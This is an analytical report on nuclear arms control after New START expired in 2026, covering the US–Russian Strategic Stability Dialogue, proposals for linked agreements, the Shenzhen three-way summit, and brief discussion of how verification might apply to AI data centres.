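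Russia still promised to respect the numerical limits, which created an accidental test of how well a country can check a warhead limit without the other side's help. In its 2025 report, the U.S. State Department expressed "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought it had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of that year and might have exceeded it slightly at times. The Federation takes this as evidence that satellites and other national technical means can be very effective. That seems fair for large violations, but the United States could not tell from them whether a small one had happened. Inspections would have helped, though the State Department concedes that they would not have removed all the uncertainty.

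On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year after the treaty expired if the United States acted "in a similar spirit", according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The offer included no verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied.

At the last moment, Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner discussed the treaty with Russian officials during talks on Ukraine in Abu Dhabi. Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that the two sides were close to an understanding, according to sources, but that both presidents still had to approve it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension.

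Restraint continued without an agreement, at least for a while. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). Six days later, Christopher Yeaw, a senior US arms control official, was asked about the reported deal from Abu Dhabi and replied, "I know of no such agreement" (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026). In November, just after the Shenzhen summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for expecting formal arms control talks (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026).

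### The argument over Putin's offer

Supporters saw the offer as a way to gain time for negotiations while giving up little. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told the Senate that Russia could pull ahead quickly if both countries started adding warheads to their missiles. The United States would then face a rapid Russian build-up at the same time as the Chinese one.

Russia and the United States both have room to add many warheads to their missiles, because they removed some to meet the treaty's limits. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could add up to 400 on land and, realistically, 400 to 500 at sea. Loading the American submarines would take many months, since each would have to return to port, and part of the increase on land would take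 years.

American critics objected to the treaty's terms as well as to Russia's behaviour. New START did not limit tactical nuclear weapons, and Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, called Russia's lead in them an "intolerable disadvantage". Yeaw argued that the framework was outdated because it did not constrain China, RFE/RL reported. Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said New START came from "a bygone era", according to Bloomberg Government's *End of US-Russia Nuclear Pact Inspires Limits on New Weapons* (2026).

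The most obvious objection to Putin's offer, its lack of verification, is weaker than it looks. Turning the offer down did not restore any inspections, and the United States has the same satellites either way. The State Department's findings suggest that those satellites would detect a large build-up. The main danger was that Russia would secretly add a few dozen warheads while the United States held back, which would hardly matter when each side already had around 1,550.

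The China objection is more serious, because a limit that works between the United States and Russia may not suit the United States when it has to deter China as well. But China's arsenal is still far smaller than either of theirs, and the offer was only for a year. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) maintains that the existing American force is more than enough to deter every adversary. People who disagree could still have accepted a short pause and used it to prepare, though a permanent limit would be a much harder choice.

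Putin's offer to keep New START's limits had a less obvious gap. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, so both countries could load more weapons onto their bombers without exceeding the limits. This is the quickest way for the United States to deploy more nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the United States could load hundreds within days or weeks, and that Russia could also load hundreds relatively quickly.

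### What neither side can now see, and what could be saved

The United States no longer receives a list of how many warheads are on each Russian missile, can no longer open a missile to check the count, and is no longer notified when missiles enter or leave service. The Federation warns that without this information, planners on both sides will rely more on worst-case assumptions, which could lead both to build more weapons than they otherwise would.

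Russia has lost the same view of American forces. To comply with the treaty, the United States disabled four missile tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines, and Russian inspectors had the right to check that these tubes still could not launch missiles. The United States can now reopen the tubes, and Russia no longer has the right to check them. In 2025 Congress provided $62 million for conversion work after 1 March 2026.

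The Federation considers a return of on-site inspections implausible while relations remain this bad. One of its analysts and Igor Morić of Princeton University have proposed "Cooperative Technical Means" instead. Countries would agree to check each other with government or commercial satellites, which could count fixed and mobile launchers and track bombers. The 1991 START treaty offers a partial precedent because it let each side ask the other to display mobile launchers in the open for satellites to observe.

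This would suit a limit on launchers better than a limit on warheads, which satellites usually cannot see. It would also work only if neither side interfered with the other's satellites, and New START's ban on such interference has expired. Renewing the ban would be a sensible first step and would not require either side to reveal anything new.

The twice-yearly figures and the notifications also look worth reviving. Neither requires foreign inspectors, and both countries kept exchanging them for almost three years after inspections stopped. A government would find it easier to lie without inspections, but a photograph or a defector might later contradict a false figure for a particular base, a risk the government would avoid by giving no figure. Advance notice of missile launches is more secure than the rest because it is based on a separate 1988 agreement that did not expire with New START.

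### Which parts could work for AI

Some of these instruments could also be used for AI data centres. A commission that meets regularly and in private could discuss suspicious data centres as well as silos. Governments could also declare their largest data centres, notify each other of new ones and give identifiers to the specialised chips inside. A chip, like a missile, can be in only one place at a time, so inspectors could check a random sample against a list, using the same arithmetic as in the table above.

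The warhead count is much harder to adapt to AI. Removing warheads from a missile takes a crew and equipment, so restricting movement at a base preserves the evidence until inspectors arrive. A technician could replace or delete an AI model long before inspectors reached the building.

Small violations also matter more with software. New START could work even if inspectors had a good chance of missing eight extra warheads. But an undeclared copy of an AI model can do everything the declared copy can if its owner has the chips to run it, so a list that is 99 percent accurate could still leave out a fully capable model.

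The covers that hid the warheads' design have no obvious equivalent for AI either. To find out what a model can do, inspectors would have to test it or examine it closely, and might then learn what its owner most wants to keep from a rival.

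## The US–Russian Strategic Stability Dialogue and the idea of several linked agreements

When Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START in early 2021, their governments gained five years to work out what should follow it. The official talks on that question, the Strategic Stability Dialogue, lasted less than a year. The two sides met three times and reached no agreement before Washington broke off the talks over the invasion of Ukraine. Both governments had to decide what to discuss, whom to send and how much to tell the public, and negotiators in any new talks will face the same choices. During the dialogue, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, also suggested replacing the single treaty with several agreements, some legally binding and some not, an idea that experts have since developed.

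### Three meetings in six months

Biden and Putin launched the dialogue in Geneva on 16 June 2021. In their *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Vladimir Vladimirovich Putin of Russia* (2021), they promised "deliberate and robust" talks to prepare for "future arms control and risk reduction measures". The three-paragraph statement names no weapons to limit and sets no deadline. Biden said they would know within six months to a year whether the dialogue mattered (Reif and Bugos, 2021, *U.S., Russia Agree to Strategic Stability Dialogue*).

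Earlier talks had gone badly. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Russian-U.S. Strategic Stability Talks* (2020), a brief from a group of American, German and Russian experts, recounts that Washington suspended talks after Russia took Crimea in 2014 and resumed them in 2017. The American delegation then changed leaders several times, while Ryabkov led the Russian one throughout. Arguments over violations of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty often dominated the meetings until the treaty collapsed in 2019. The commission suggests that the treaty's collapse may have made the talks easier, since the accusations no longer mattered.

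The first round of the new dialogue took place on 28 July 2021. Ryabkov again led for Russia, and Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman led an American team that included officials from the Defense and Energy departments. At the second round, on 30 September, the two sides set up two working groups. Bugos (2021), in *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups*, suggests that the Working Group on Principles and Objectives for Future Arms Control might outline a successor to New START, and that the Working Group on Capabilities and Actions With Strategic Effects might discuss tactical nuclear weapons and long-range conventional missiles. The groups were supposed to meet before the third round.

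But by December, US officials were saying that Russia had gathered around 100,000 troops near Ukraine. On 17 December Russia published two draft agreements that would have barred NATO from expanding further east and the United States from keeping nuclear weapons abroad (Kimball and Bugos, 2022, *U.S., Russia Broaden Strategic Dialogue*). The third round, on 10 January 2022, dealt largely with these demands. Sherman called it an "extraordinary" session because no expert meetings had come before it, according to *US-Russia Strategic Stability Dialogue takes place in Geneva*, an online news report.

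The session lasted eight hours. The Moscow Times reported that Sherman called the demand on NATO expansion a "non-starter" but offered reciprocal steps on missile placements and military exercises. Ryabkov was not interested in discussing the missiles that the INF Treaty had banned unless the talks also covered Russia's other demands. This was a missed opportunity, because both governments were willing to discuss those missiles. Putin had been proposing a moratorium on deploying them since 2019 and had later offered mutual verification, but Russia's insistence on settling NATO's future at the same time hindered progress.

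Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. Within two days the State Department suspended the dialogue.

### What belonged on the agenda

The United States wanted to talk mainly about Russian nuclear weapons. Bonnie Jenkins, its senior arms control official, listed three aims: limit new kinds of long-range delivery systems, cover all warheads, including tactical ones, and keep limits on the forces New START already covered.

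Russia wanted a "new security equation" that covered every weapon affecting strategic stability, whether nuclear or conventional, offensive or defensive. Its main concern was American missile defence, which it saw as a threat to its ability to retaliate. At the July meeting, American officials replied that their defences were meant to counter Iran and North Korea, the Arms Control Association reported.

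This dispute was much older than the dialogue. CSIS's *The Future of U.S.-Russian Arms Control* describes more than a decade of paralysis over what to negotiate. Russia wanted to agree on a broad agenda, including missile defence, before it negotiated any single item. The United States would not negotiate missile defence until Russia was willing to discuss tactical nuclear weapons. Each side kept its unrestricted weapons as insurance against the other's, so neither wanted to go first.

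The two governments never fully settled whether the talks should cover cyber and space. Before the 2021 summit, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, left the question open, while Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that anything affecting strategic stability must be discussed. The July round touched on space, cyber policy and the strategic implications of AI, but none of these got its own working group. The Trump administration's 2020 talks had included a separate group on space.

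Cyber issues had a separate channel, run by the two countries' security councils. Romashkina (2022), in *Impact of ICT on the Level of Strategic Stability*, counts five rounds of consultations in it. According to this Russian account, the Americans mainly wanted Moscow to stop criminal gangs from attacking companies with ransomware, while Russia also wanted to discuss cyberattacks on military command systems. Russia's ambassador in Washington claimed "small but concrete results" against hackers. If that claim is accurate, the separate channel achieved more in a few months than the main dialogue, though on an easier problem.

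The best place to draw the line is probably between cyberattacks that could affect a country's ability to retaliate, such as one on its nuclear command system, and those that could not, such as a ransomware attack on a meat-processing plant. American and Russian experts similarly recommended separating threats to strategic systems from other hacking, in unofficial talks that CSIS and the Moscow-based PIR Center hosted in late 2020. Some wanted a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command to be the first priority. Romashkina, writing for another unofficial dialogue, run by the Stimson Center in Washington, also favours a political commitment of this kind.

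Unofficial talks are useful for finding such overlaps because participants can discuss a concession without committing their governments to it. The talks cannot settle whether a government would accept the concession.

### How to organise the talks

A broad agenda gives each side something to gain but also more to argue about. One participant in the CSIS talks warned that negotiations would collapse if they tried to cover everything at once. The second working group's name, "Capabilities and actions with strategic effects", was vague enough to cover both sides' concerns, which presumably made it easier to agree on than a list of weapons. But it also left more room to add issues. On 10 December 2021 Ryabkov said that the "actions" should include NATO's expansion, as Tomero (2021), a former Pentagon official, notes in *US-Russia Strategic Stability Dialogue*.

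The level of the delegations was a reasonable compromise. Sherman and Ryabkov were senior enough to speak for several departments, and lower-ranking officials were to lead the working groups. In January, Lieutenant General James Mingus accompanied Sherman and Colonel General Aleksandr Fomin accompanied Ryabkov, according to bm.ge, a Georgian news site. Military officers can explain what a missile is for and how a proposed limit would affect war plans, which diplomats may not know. But only the two presidents could decide whether missile defence was negotiable.

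Separate working groups let experts make progress on one subject while another is stuck. In a 2020 brief, the Deep Cuts Commission recommended four tracks: long-range offensive weapons, shorter-range systems, space and missile defence together, and risk reduction. It modelled this approach on the US–Soviet talks of 1985, which had three parallel groups. The commission also argues that progress on one track can help another, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II arms treaty two months after agreeing on a draft convention on radiological weapons. The timing alone is weak evidence, since negotiators might have finished SALT II anyway.

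The two governments kept the content of the talks largely confidential. Their statement after the September round called the discussion "intensive and substantive", named the two groups and revealed little else. Privacy lets a delegation test an offer without defending it at home, but it worries people who will be affected by the result. During the earlier talks, some Europeans had feared that Washington and Moscow would make a deal at their expense. Sherman therefore went to Brussels after the January session to brief NATO, according to the US Department of State's *Deputy Secretary Sherman's Participation in an Extraordinary Session* (2022). Russia had given up much of the benefit of privacy when it published its draft agreements in December, because everyone could then see if it backed down.

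### Should talks continue during a war?

Keeping arms control separate from other disputes is called compartmentalisation, and making progress on one issue depend on another is called linkage. American and Russian officials have both favoured each approach at different times. Washington suspended talks over Crimea in 2014. In March 2018, Moscow cancelled a round because Washington had refused consultations on cybersecurity. Washington stopped the dialogue in 2022, and nine months later Russia postponed a meeting of New START's commission. Ryabkov explained that arms control was not "immune" to other events, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Delay of Scheduled Meeting on New START Irresponsible*.

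The United States justified stopping the dialogue by questioning Russia's good faith. Bugos (2022) reports in *Russian-U.S. Arms Dialogue Remains Uncertain* that Mallory Stewart, a senior State Department official, said it was hard to see how Russia would take diplomacy seriously while it was invading Ukraine. She asked for some sign that talks would be more than "just another meeting in Geneva". The counterargument is that the risk of nuclear war had risen, so each side had more need to understand the other. Putin had raised the alert level of Russia's nuclear forces in the first days of the war.

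Both arguments have some force, but they apply to different kinds of meeting. A high-level meeting in Geneva in March 2022 might have suggested that the invasion had brought Russia few consequences. A private meeting of experts about how each side would interpret a missile launch would have rewarded Russia much less. The United States could have suspended the dialogue between deputy ministers and tried to keep the working groups, though Russia might not have agreed. In April 2022 the Russian foreign ministry said the dialogue was "frozen" until Russia's military operation was over, according to CGTN's *Russian foreign ministry says dialogue with U.S. on strategic stability formally 'frozen'* (2022).

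When Washington stopped the dialogue, the two sides had only begun to exchange proposals and were not close to an agreement. They mainly lost time to negotiate, because the dialogue never resumed and New START expired with no successor. Aris (2026) writes in *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US* that the Biden administration later tried to separate arms control from the war, but that by then Moscow refused. In October 2026 Ryabkov said that the only remaining arms control contacts were occasional meetings of senior officials at international events, according to the Russian news site Vesti (2026).

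### One package, several legal forms

Ryabkov had suggested in June 2021 that the dialogue might lead to a "package of interrelated arrangements" with different legal status, and that some could be open to other countries. Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva (2025) develop this idea in *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, another Deep Cuts Commission brief. They propose controlling different kinds of weapons through different agreements:

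- A legally binding treaty would limit deployed strategic weapons, which the two countries already know how to define and inspect.
- Political commitments would cover AI, offensive cyber capabilities and other new technologies.
- Tactical nuclear weapons would probably need a treaty too, because Washington wants binding limits on them.
- Where the two countries have little experience of arms control, a treaty could have weaker verification.

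The SALT I agreements of 1972 are a precedent for linked agreements, pairing a treaty limiting missile defences with a separate interim agreement on offensive weapons. Congress approved the interim agreement by simple majorities in both houses instead of by the two-thirds Senate vote required for a treaty.

AI is so hard to inspect that a treaty demanding the same standard of proof for software as for missiles would probably never be finished, which would also delay the missile limits. Political commitments are also easier to update than treaties. Fella and colleagues suggest an agreed glossary, a norm of keeping a human involved in decisions, and information exchanges between the two militaries.

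These commitments would be weak. A government could break one without the other side finding out, and vague wording would let both accuse each other without either being clearly wrong. Fella and colleagues therefore recommend deadlines and specific, verifiable actions wherever possible. For example, it would be almost impossible to show that a government had broken a promise to "use AI responsibly". If it instead promised to send officers to a meeting every March with a written account of what AI does in its early-warning system, the other side could check whether the officers came and brought the document, though not whether the document was true.

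### Woolf's four options

Fella and colleagues wrote two months before New START expired. Two weeks after the treaty expired, the American arms control specialist Amy Woolf (2026) wrote in *Four options for arms control after New START* that Washington could resume negotiations with Russia, bring China into them, pause arms control while it modernised its nuclear forces, or engage both countries without seeking a treaty.

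Woolf sees problems with the first three. Keeping to the old limits without monitoring might not serve American interests, especially if it slowed the response to China. China has long refused to join formal negotiations. A pause might strengthen Washington's negotiating position later, as its supporters hope, or it might only lead all sides to build up faster. A pause would also not suit Donald Trump, who has repeatedly said he wants to discuss nuclear weapons with Putin and Xi Jinping.

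Woolf prefers the fourth option, which has two tracks. The presidents would agree on broad principles, and expert groups from the three countries would work on practical measures such as launch notifications and rules for avoiding military accidents. The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026 was a step toward agreeing on principles, but it laid out no measures for managing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

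Woolf and the Deep Cuts brief by Fella and colleagues both favor working groups and expect political commitments to come before any new treaty. But Fella and colleagues still regard a binding treaty as the main goal and would begin with Russia alone. Woolf considers treaty negotiations unrealistic for now and doubts that cuts would suit American plans.

Woolf's approach is easier to start and requires very little of Washington, because it would leave American modernisation alone. Its weakness is that it would also leave Russian and Chinese modernisation alone, and Woolf concedes that it would do little in the near term about the growth of their forces. It would give Russia nothing on missile defence and the United States nothing on tactical weapons. A package is harder to negotiate but could include both issues.

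### Promises without inspectors

Governments can also announce cuts without negotiating, hoping that the other side will do the same. The largest example is the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–92. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush pledged to withdraw and destroy the ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons that the United States kept overseas. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with Soviet pledges within days, and Boris Yeltsin made further pledges for Russia in January 1992. Moscow promised, among other things, to remove all tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and multipurpose submarines.

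These pledges also covered long-range sea-launched cruise missiles, which the two sides could not agree to include in the 1991 START treaty and so handled through political declarations. In effect this was already a small package, with a treaty for the weapons that the two sides could agree to inspect and parallel promises for some of the rest.

Both countries greatly reduced their tactical stockpiles and limited where they deployed the remaining weapons. No treaty has covered such weapons, so these promises arguably achieved more than decades of formal talks. But they came as the Cold War was ending, when many battlefield weapons had lost much of their purpose. A country risks little by giving up weapons it no longer needs, even if the other side cheats.

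The lack of verification later became a problem. Washington accuses Moscow of never fully carrying out its pledges, and neither side has inspection records that could settle the matter. Suppose, as an invented example, that Russia started with about 10,000 tactical warheads, but American analysts knew this only to within 2,000. If Russia then truthfully announced that it had destroyed 7,500, it could have anywhere from 500 to 4,500 left. Satellites would not help much, because small warheads can be stored far from the aircraft and missiles that carry them.

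This uncertainty makes new agreements harder to reach. The Senate expects any future deal to cover Russia's tactical weapons, so negotiators would first have to count weapons that were not counted under the earlier promises. In October 2020, Russia accepted a one-year political freeze on all warheads, including tactical ones, but Washington insisted on intrusive verification and the freeze never took effect.

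Promises work better when other countries can check them without permission. A moratorium on nuclear testing is a good candidate because a global network of sensors can detect nuclear explosions. Disputes can still arise, and according to the Arms Control Association, American and Chinese officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss a US allegation that China had resumed testing. But a large test would be very hard to hide, unlike a few hundred extra warheads in a depot, which might never be found.

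### A package with a trade inside it

Fella and colleagues mention a possible trade. The United States would reaffirm the statement in New START's preamble that offensive and defensive weapons affect each other. In return, Russia could agree to include its Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile and Poseidon nuclear-powered torpedo in a future treaty. As it stands, this looks like a poor deal for Moscow, which would accept binding limits on weapons in exchange for a statement Washington has already signed.

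A fairer version would have the United States tell Russia each year how many interceptors it has and how many it plans to build. Russian experts at the CSIS talks said that current American defences might not upset the balance, but that they worried more about future improvements. Sharing future plans would address that worry directly, but it would be politically difficult in Washington, where the Trump administration is pursuing a much larger missile defence project called Golden Dome.

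The table shows a hypothetical package built around this trade. The scores are invented and stand for how much each government gains or loses from each part.

| Part | Legal form | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cap of 1,550 deployed warheads, with inspections | Treaty | +3 | +3 |
| Limits on Burevestnik and Poseidon | Protocol to the treaty | +4 | −2 |
| Yearly US figures and plans for interceptors | Political commitment | −2 | +4 |
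| No cyberattacks on nuclear command, and regular military talks on AI | Political commitment | +1 | +1 |
| Whole package | | +6 | +6 |

Russia would reject the second part on its own, and the United States would reject the third, but together the two parts give each side a gain of two. This is the best argument for linkage, since a narrow agenda makes such a trade impossible. It also explains why the two governments found it so hard to agree on an agenda.

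The two halves of the trade have different legal forms, however, and a new American president could drop the political commitment on taking office. Russia would want protection against that, so the protocol could provide for the limits on Burevestnik and Poseidon to lapse if the United States stops supplying its figures.

### Can one failure bring down the rest?

The Deep Cuts Commission's 2020 brief warned against talks in which "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", and against "hostage taking", where one dispute holds up everything else. The same danger continues after signing if every part of a package depends on every other, because a dispute about interceptors could then end warhead inspections.

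Suppose each of the four parts has an 80 percent chance of surviving for five years, independently of the others. If the failure of any part ends the whole package, the package has about a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) of surviving, and its expected value to each side falls from 6 points to about 2.5. If only the two halves of the trade depend on each other, the expected value is about 4.5. Making those two halves independent as well would not work for long, because each government would be tempted to drop the half it disliked and keep the other.

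In practice, the four parts' chances are not independent. Within a year of the invasion of Ukraine, Washington had suspended the dialogue and Moscow had suspended its participation in New START. Separating the parts has no benefit if the same crisis would destroy them all.

Linkage might also make each part more likely to survive, since a government that values the warhead cap would be more reluctant to break its promise on cyberattacks. In this example, full linkage would be worth it if it raised each part's chance of survival from 80 to about 93 percent. The history of the dialogue gives little reason to expect such an increase. Russia linked the INF missiles to NATO expansion and obtained neither a missile agreement nor a promise from NATO. Some arrangements with their own legal basis lasted longer. The two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which pass messages between the governments,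 were still operating in late 2025, according to Fella and colleagues, and the 1988 agreement on notifying missile launches outlived New START.

A package should therefore link only the concessions that the two sides would exchange for one another. The military talks on AI would demand little of either side and would not need to be part of any trade, so they could begin before the treaty was ready and continue if it failed. However, Moscow may not accept this separation. According to Kommersant, Ryabkov said after the Shenzhen summit that it would be rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing. Russia had made a similar argument in 2021.

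## The Shenzhen summit and three-way nuclear talks

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, nine months after New START expired. It was the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They talked for about 80 minutes and issued a joint declaration. The American version is the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) and the Chinese one is Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), and each government put its own country first in the title.

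The declaration has a short introduction and four numbered points. Three of them concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The fourth is about nuclear weapons and is 36 words long. The presidents use it to reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and to promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They name no weapon to limit, no number, no date, no place and no official to run the talks. They also commit to "maintaining strategic stability" in the introduction, without defining the term.

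Preventing proliferation is probably the easier half of the promised agenda. All three countries lose influence when another state gets nuclear weapons, and they could cooperate to prevent this without giving up any warheads. Trump spoke at the summit of jointly preventing proliferation, according to Xinhua's *Trump stresses responsibility of U.S., China, Russia for world peace, stability* (2026). But the three governments disagree about Iran, with which the United States went to war in 2026, so even this half may be difficult.

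### An old sentence and its record

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. The P5 leaders repeated it on 3 January 2022 in a joint statement that went further than the Shenzhen declaration. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the 2022 statement included "the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons". The leaders also reaffirmed that none of their weapons were aimed at one another or any other state, but nobody could check this, and a crew can retarget a missile quickly.

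Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, calls the new declaration "useful but woefully insufficient". Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, a line-by-line reading for Newsweek, finds almost nothing binding in it. Croucher contrasts it with the 1987 Reagan–Gorbachev summit, where the leaders welcomed a specific agreement to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals.

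This is a fair reading of the text, but a thin declaration can still come before real progress. The 1985 sentence set no limits either, and two years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty. In 2022 the P5 repeated the sentence 52 days before Russia invaded Ukraine. The P5 had no arms control negotiations under way at the time, whereas American and Soviet negotiators had already been meeting in Geneva for eight months when the 1985 sentence was issued. The Shenzhen declaration looks more like the 2022 case.

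### AI and the follow-up

Eight days before the summit, the South China Morning Post reported that negotiators from the three countries were discussing a commitment to restrict AI in nuclear command. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relays the report, whose unnamed sources said that negotiators had narrowed the agenda to subjects where agreement seemed possible, and that Ukraine and the Korean peninsula had mostly dropped off it.

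The declaration does not mention AI, and none of the governments has explained why. The negotiators may have run out of time or failed to agree on wording, or the sources may have exaggerated how far the talks had got. The report was not entirely accurate about the meeting, since the leaders did discuss Ukraine and Korea, according to the Arms Control Association. China and the United States had already affirmed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a three-way commitment would mainly have added Russia. The Korea Times reported that Trump said afterwards that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but this was not a commitment by all three.

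By early December the three governments had not announced a follow-up meeting. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that they would stay in touch at working level. On 25 November Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that the foreign ministries would continue the work, but that no three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet, according to the Russian news site Life.ru. He added that the ministries could arrange such contacts themselves. Sergei Ryabkov saw no grounds for formal talks but said that the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer (Kommersant). At a press conference, Putin said that only God knew what would happen next, but that he hoped the meeting would have some continuation, according to a transcript in the Russian newspaper Zavtra.

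### Who should take part

The United States wants China included in nuclear talks. Christopher Yeaw, the senior arms control official, said in February that Washington had proposed "multilateral strategic stability talks" after New START expired. Thomas DiNanno, Yeaw's superior, named two priorities: covering all Russian nuclear weapons and dealing with the growth of China's stockpile. Trump has been more flexible. In January he told The New York Times that it would be appropriate for China to join a new treaty, "but I would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese", as Liang reports.

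China has long held that the countries with the largest arsenals must cut first. The day after New START expired, its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" and that Russia and the United States had "special and primary responsibilities". Shen also urged Washington to accept Putin's offer to keep the old limits, which would not have applied to China.

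In Shenzhen, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian nuclear cuts. His statement released before the meeting called nuclear weapons a "Sword of Damocles" that countries should prohibit and destroy over time, but the Arms Control Association noticed that it left out the demand. The omission could be a sign of flexibility, or it could be courtesy, since Xi was the host and the statement was brief. It would be much stronger evidence of a change if Chinese diplomats also dropped the demand in negotiations, where wording matters more.

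Russia says that if China joins, Britain and France must join too. Ibrahim (2026), in *From Treaty to Uncertainty*, adds that Moscow accepts the American wish to cover every type of nuclear weapon. The demand about Britain and France has some numerical basis, since their stockpiles, 225 and 290 warheads by the estimates given earlier, would raise the total for the three Western nuclear powers to 4,215, close to Russia's 4,400. In Moscow's view, a treaty without the two countries would leave 515 of its opponents' warheads outside the limits, but Washington sees those warheads as belonging to independent governments that the United States cannot sign for.

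These positions are hard to reconcile. The United States gives priority to bringing China in, China will join only if the United States and Russia make cuts, and Russia makes China's membership conditional on including two countries that have not asked to join. Each government can therefore say it supports talks while waiting for others to act.

### Why three-way parity is impossible

Two rivals can agree on equal numbers, as the United States and Russia did in New START. With three, a government may worry that the other two will act together, and may want as many warheads as both of them combined. All three cannot have this. Let *A*, *R* and *C* stand for the American, Russian and Chinese totals. The three demands are:

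- *A* ≥ *R* + *C*
- *R* ≥ *A* + *C*
- *C* ≥ *A* + *R*

Adding them gives *A* + *R* + *C* ≥ 2(*A* + *R* + *C*). Warhead counts cannot be negative, so this is true only if all three are zero. A country with at least as many warheads as the other two combined has at least half of the total, and three countries cannot each have half.

The table applies this to the estimated military stockpiles.

| State | Stockpile | Other two combined | Difference |
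|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 3,700 | 5,020 | −1,320 |
| Russia | 4,400 | 4,320 | +80 |
| China | 620 | 8,100 | −7,480 |

Only Russia meets the condition now, by a margin of 80, and Western analysts' estimates of its stockpile differ by more than that.

The problem arises even if China makes no such demand. If the United States and Russia both insist on matching the other two countries combined, each needs at least half of the total, which leaves nothing for China. Suppose China stays at 620 warheads. The United States builds up to 5,020 to match Russia and China, Russia responds by going to 5,640, and the United States then needs 6,260. Each response is 620 warheads larger than the last.

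If each country makes the milder demand of having at least half as many warheads as the other two combined, all three can be satisfied, but only when their totals are exactly equal. Equality is therefore the most that all three can have at once, and even then each must accept that the others would outnumber it two to one if they joined forces. Reaching equality would require either China to build thousands of warheads or the other two to dismantle thousands.

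No government has publicly adopted the rule of matching the other two combined, and deterrence doesn't require it. Suppose 200 surviving warheads are enough to deter any one opponent. A country with 400 on submarines that nobody can find could deter two opponents at once, however many warheads they had, and all three countries could do this at the same time. But if planners also want to be able to destroy the opponents' weapons, the number of warheads they need rises with the opponents' totals. Ibrahim expects something like this in the United States, where the growth of China's arsenal would lead to new targeting plans that require more deployed warheads.

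### Ways around the problem

One answer is unequal ceilings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave the United States, Britain and Japan battleship tonnage in a ratio of 5:5:3. It stopped a costly race for over a decade, but many Japanese officers resented their lower limit, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. A ceiling that marks China as a lesser power could cause similar resentment there.

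On the morning of the summit, Trump described something like an opening bid, telling Fox News that the Chinese say they will stop building if the United States cuts 2,000 warheads. If he described China's view accurately, the offer is interesting because the United States would still have about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times as many as China. But Russia would have 4,400, so Washington could hardly accept the trade unless Moscow also made a large cut.

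Warheads would also be difficult to count. New START limited deployed warheads, but China keeps at most a few dozen with operational forces, so a similar limit would leave out nearly all of its arsenal. A limit on total stockpiles would cover the rest, but inspectors would have to count warheads in storage, which New START did not allow.

Kimball proposes a freeze instead. The P5 would stop increasing their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and would pledge not to load more warheads onto the missiles and bombers they already have. This would set unequal ceilings at today's levels, but no government would have to negotiate a ratio or destroy any weapons. Satellites could check much of the pledge on missiles and bombers, but not the one on warheads. China would give up the most, because it is building up its arsenal while the others are mainly replacing old weapons.

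Limits on particular types of weapon avoid the contest over totals. They could be based on a trade like the one suggested earlier for Washington and Moscow, with China accepting fewer silos in return for restraint on American missile defence. Without a trade, they work only if none of the countries needs that type of weapon. Albertson (2026, *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*) thinks that twenty years ago the United States could have seriously proposed extending the INF Treaty's ban on medium-range missiles to more countries. The same proposal today would be for show, because China has built a large force of these missiles.

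Rules of conduct, such as promises to announce missile tests or not to interfere with another country's warning satellites, apply equally to a country with 620 warheads and one with 4,400. They do nothing to stop a build-up, but they are the only one of these options that doesn't require countries to agree first on how to handle their unequal arsenals.

### One table, two tables or five chairs

The one real advantage of three-way talks is that Washington could settle limits on Russian and Chinese forces together. But a quarrel between any two of the countries can stop the talks for all three. China declined to continue nuclear arms control talks with the United States after one meeting in November 2023, because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. Washington had broken off its dialogue with Moscow over Ukraine in 2022. In three-way talks, either dispute would have halted Washington's negotiations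 with both countries.

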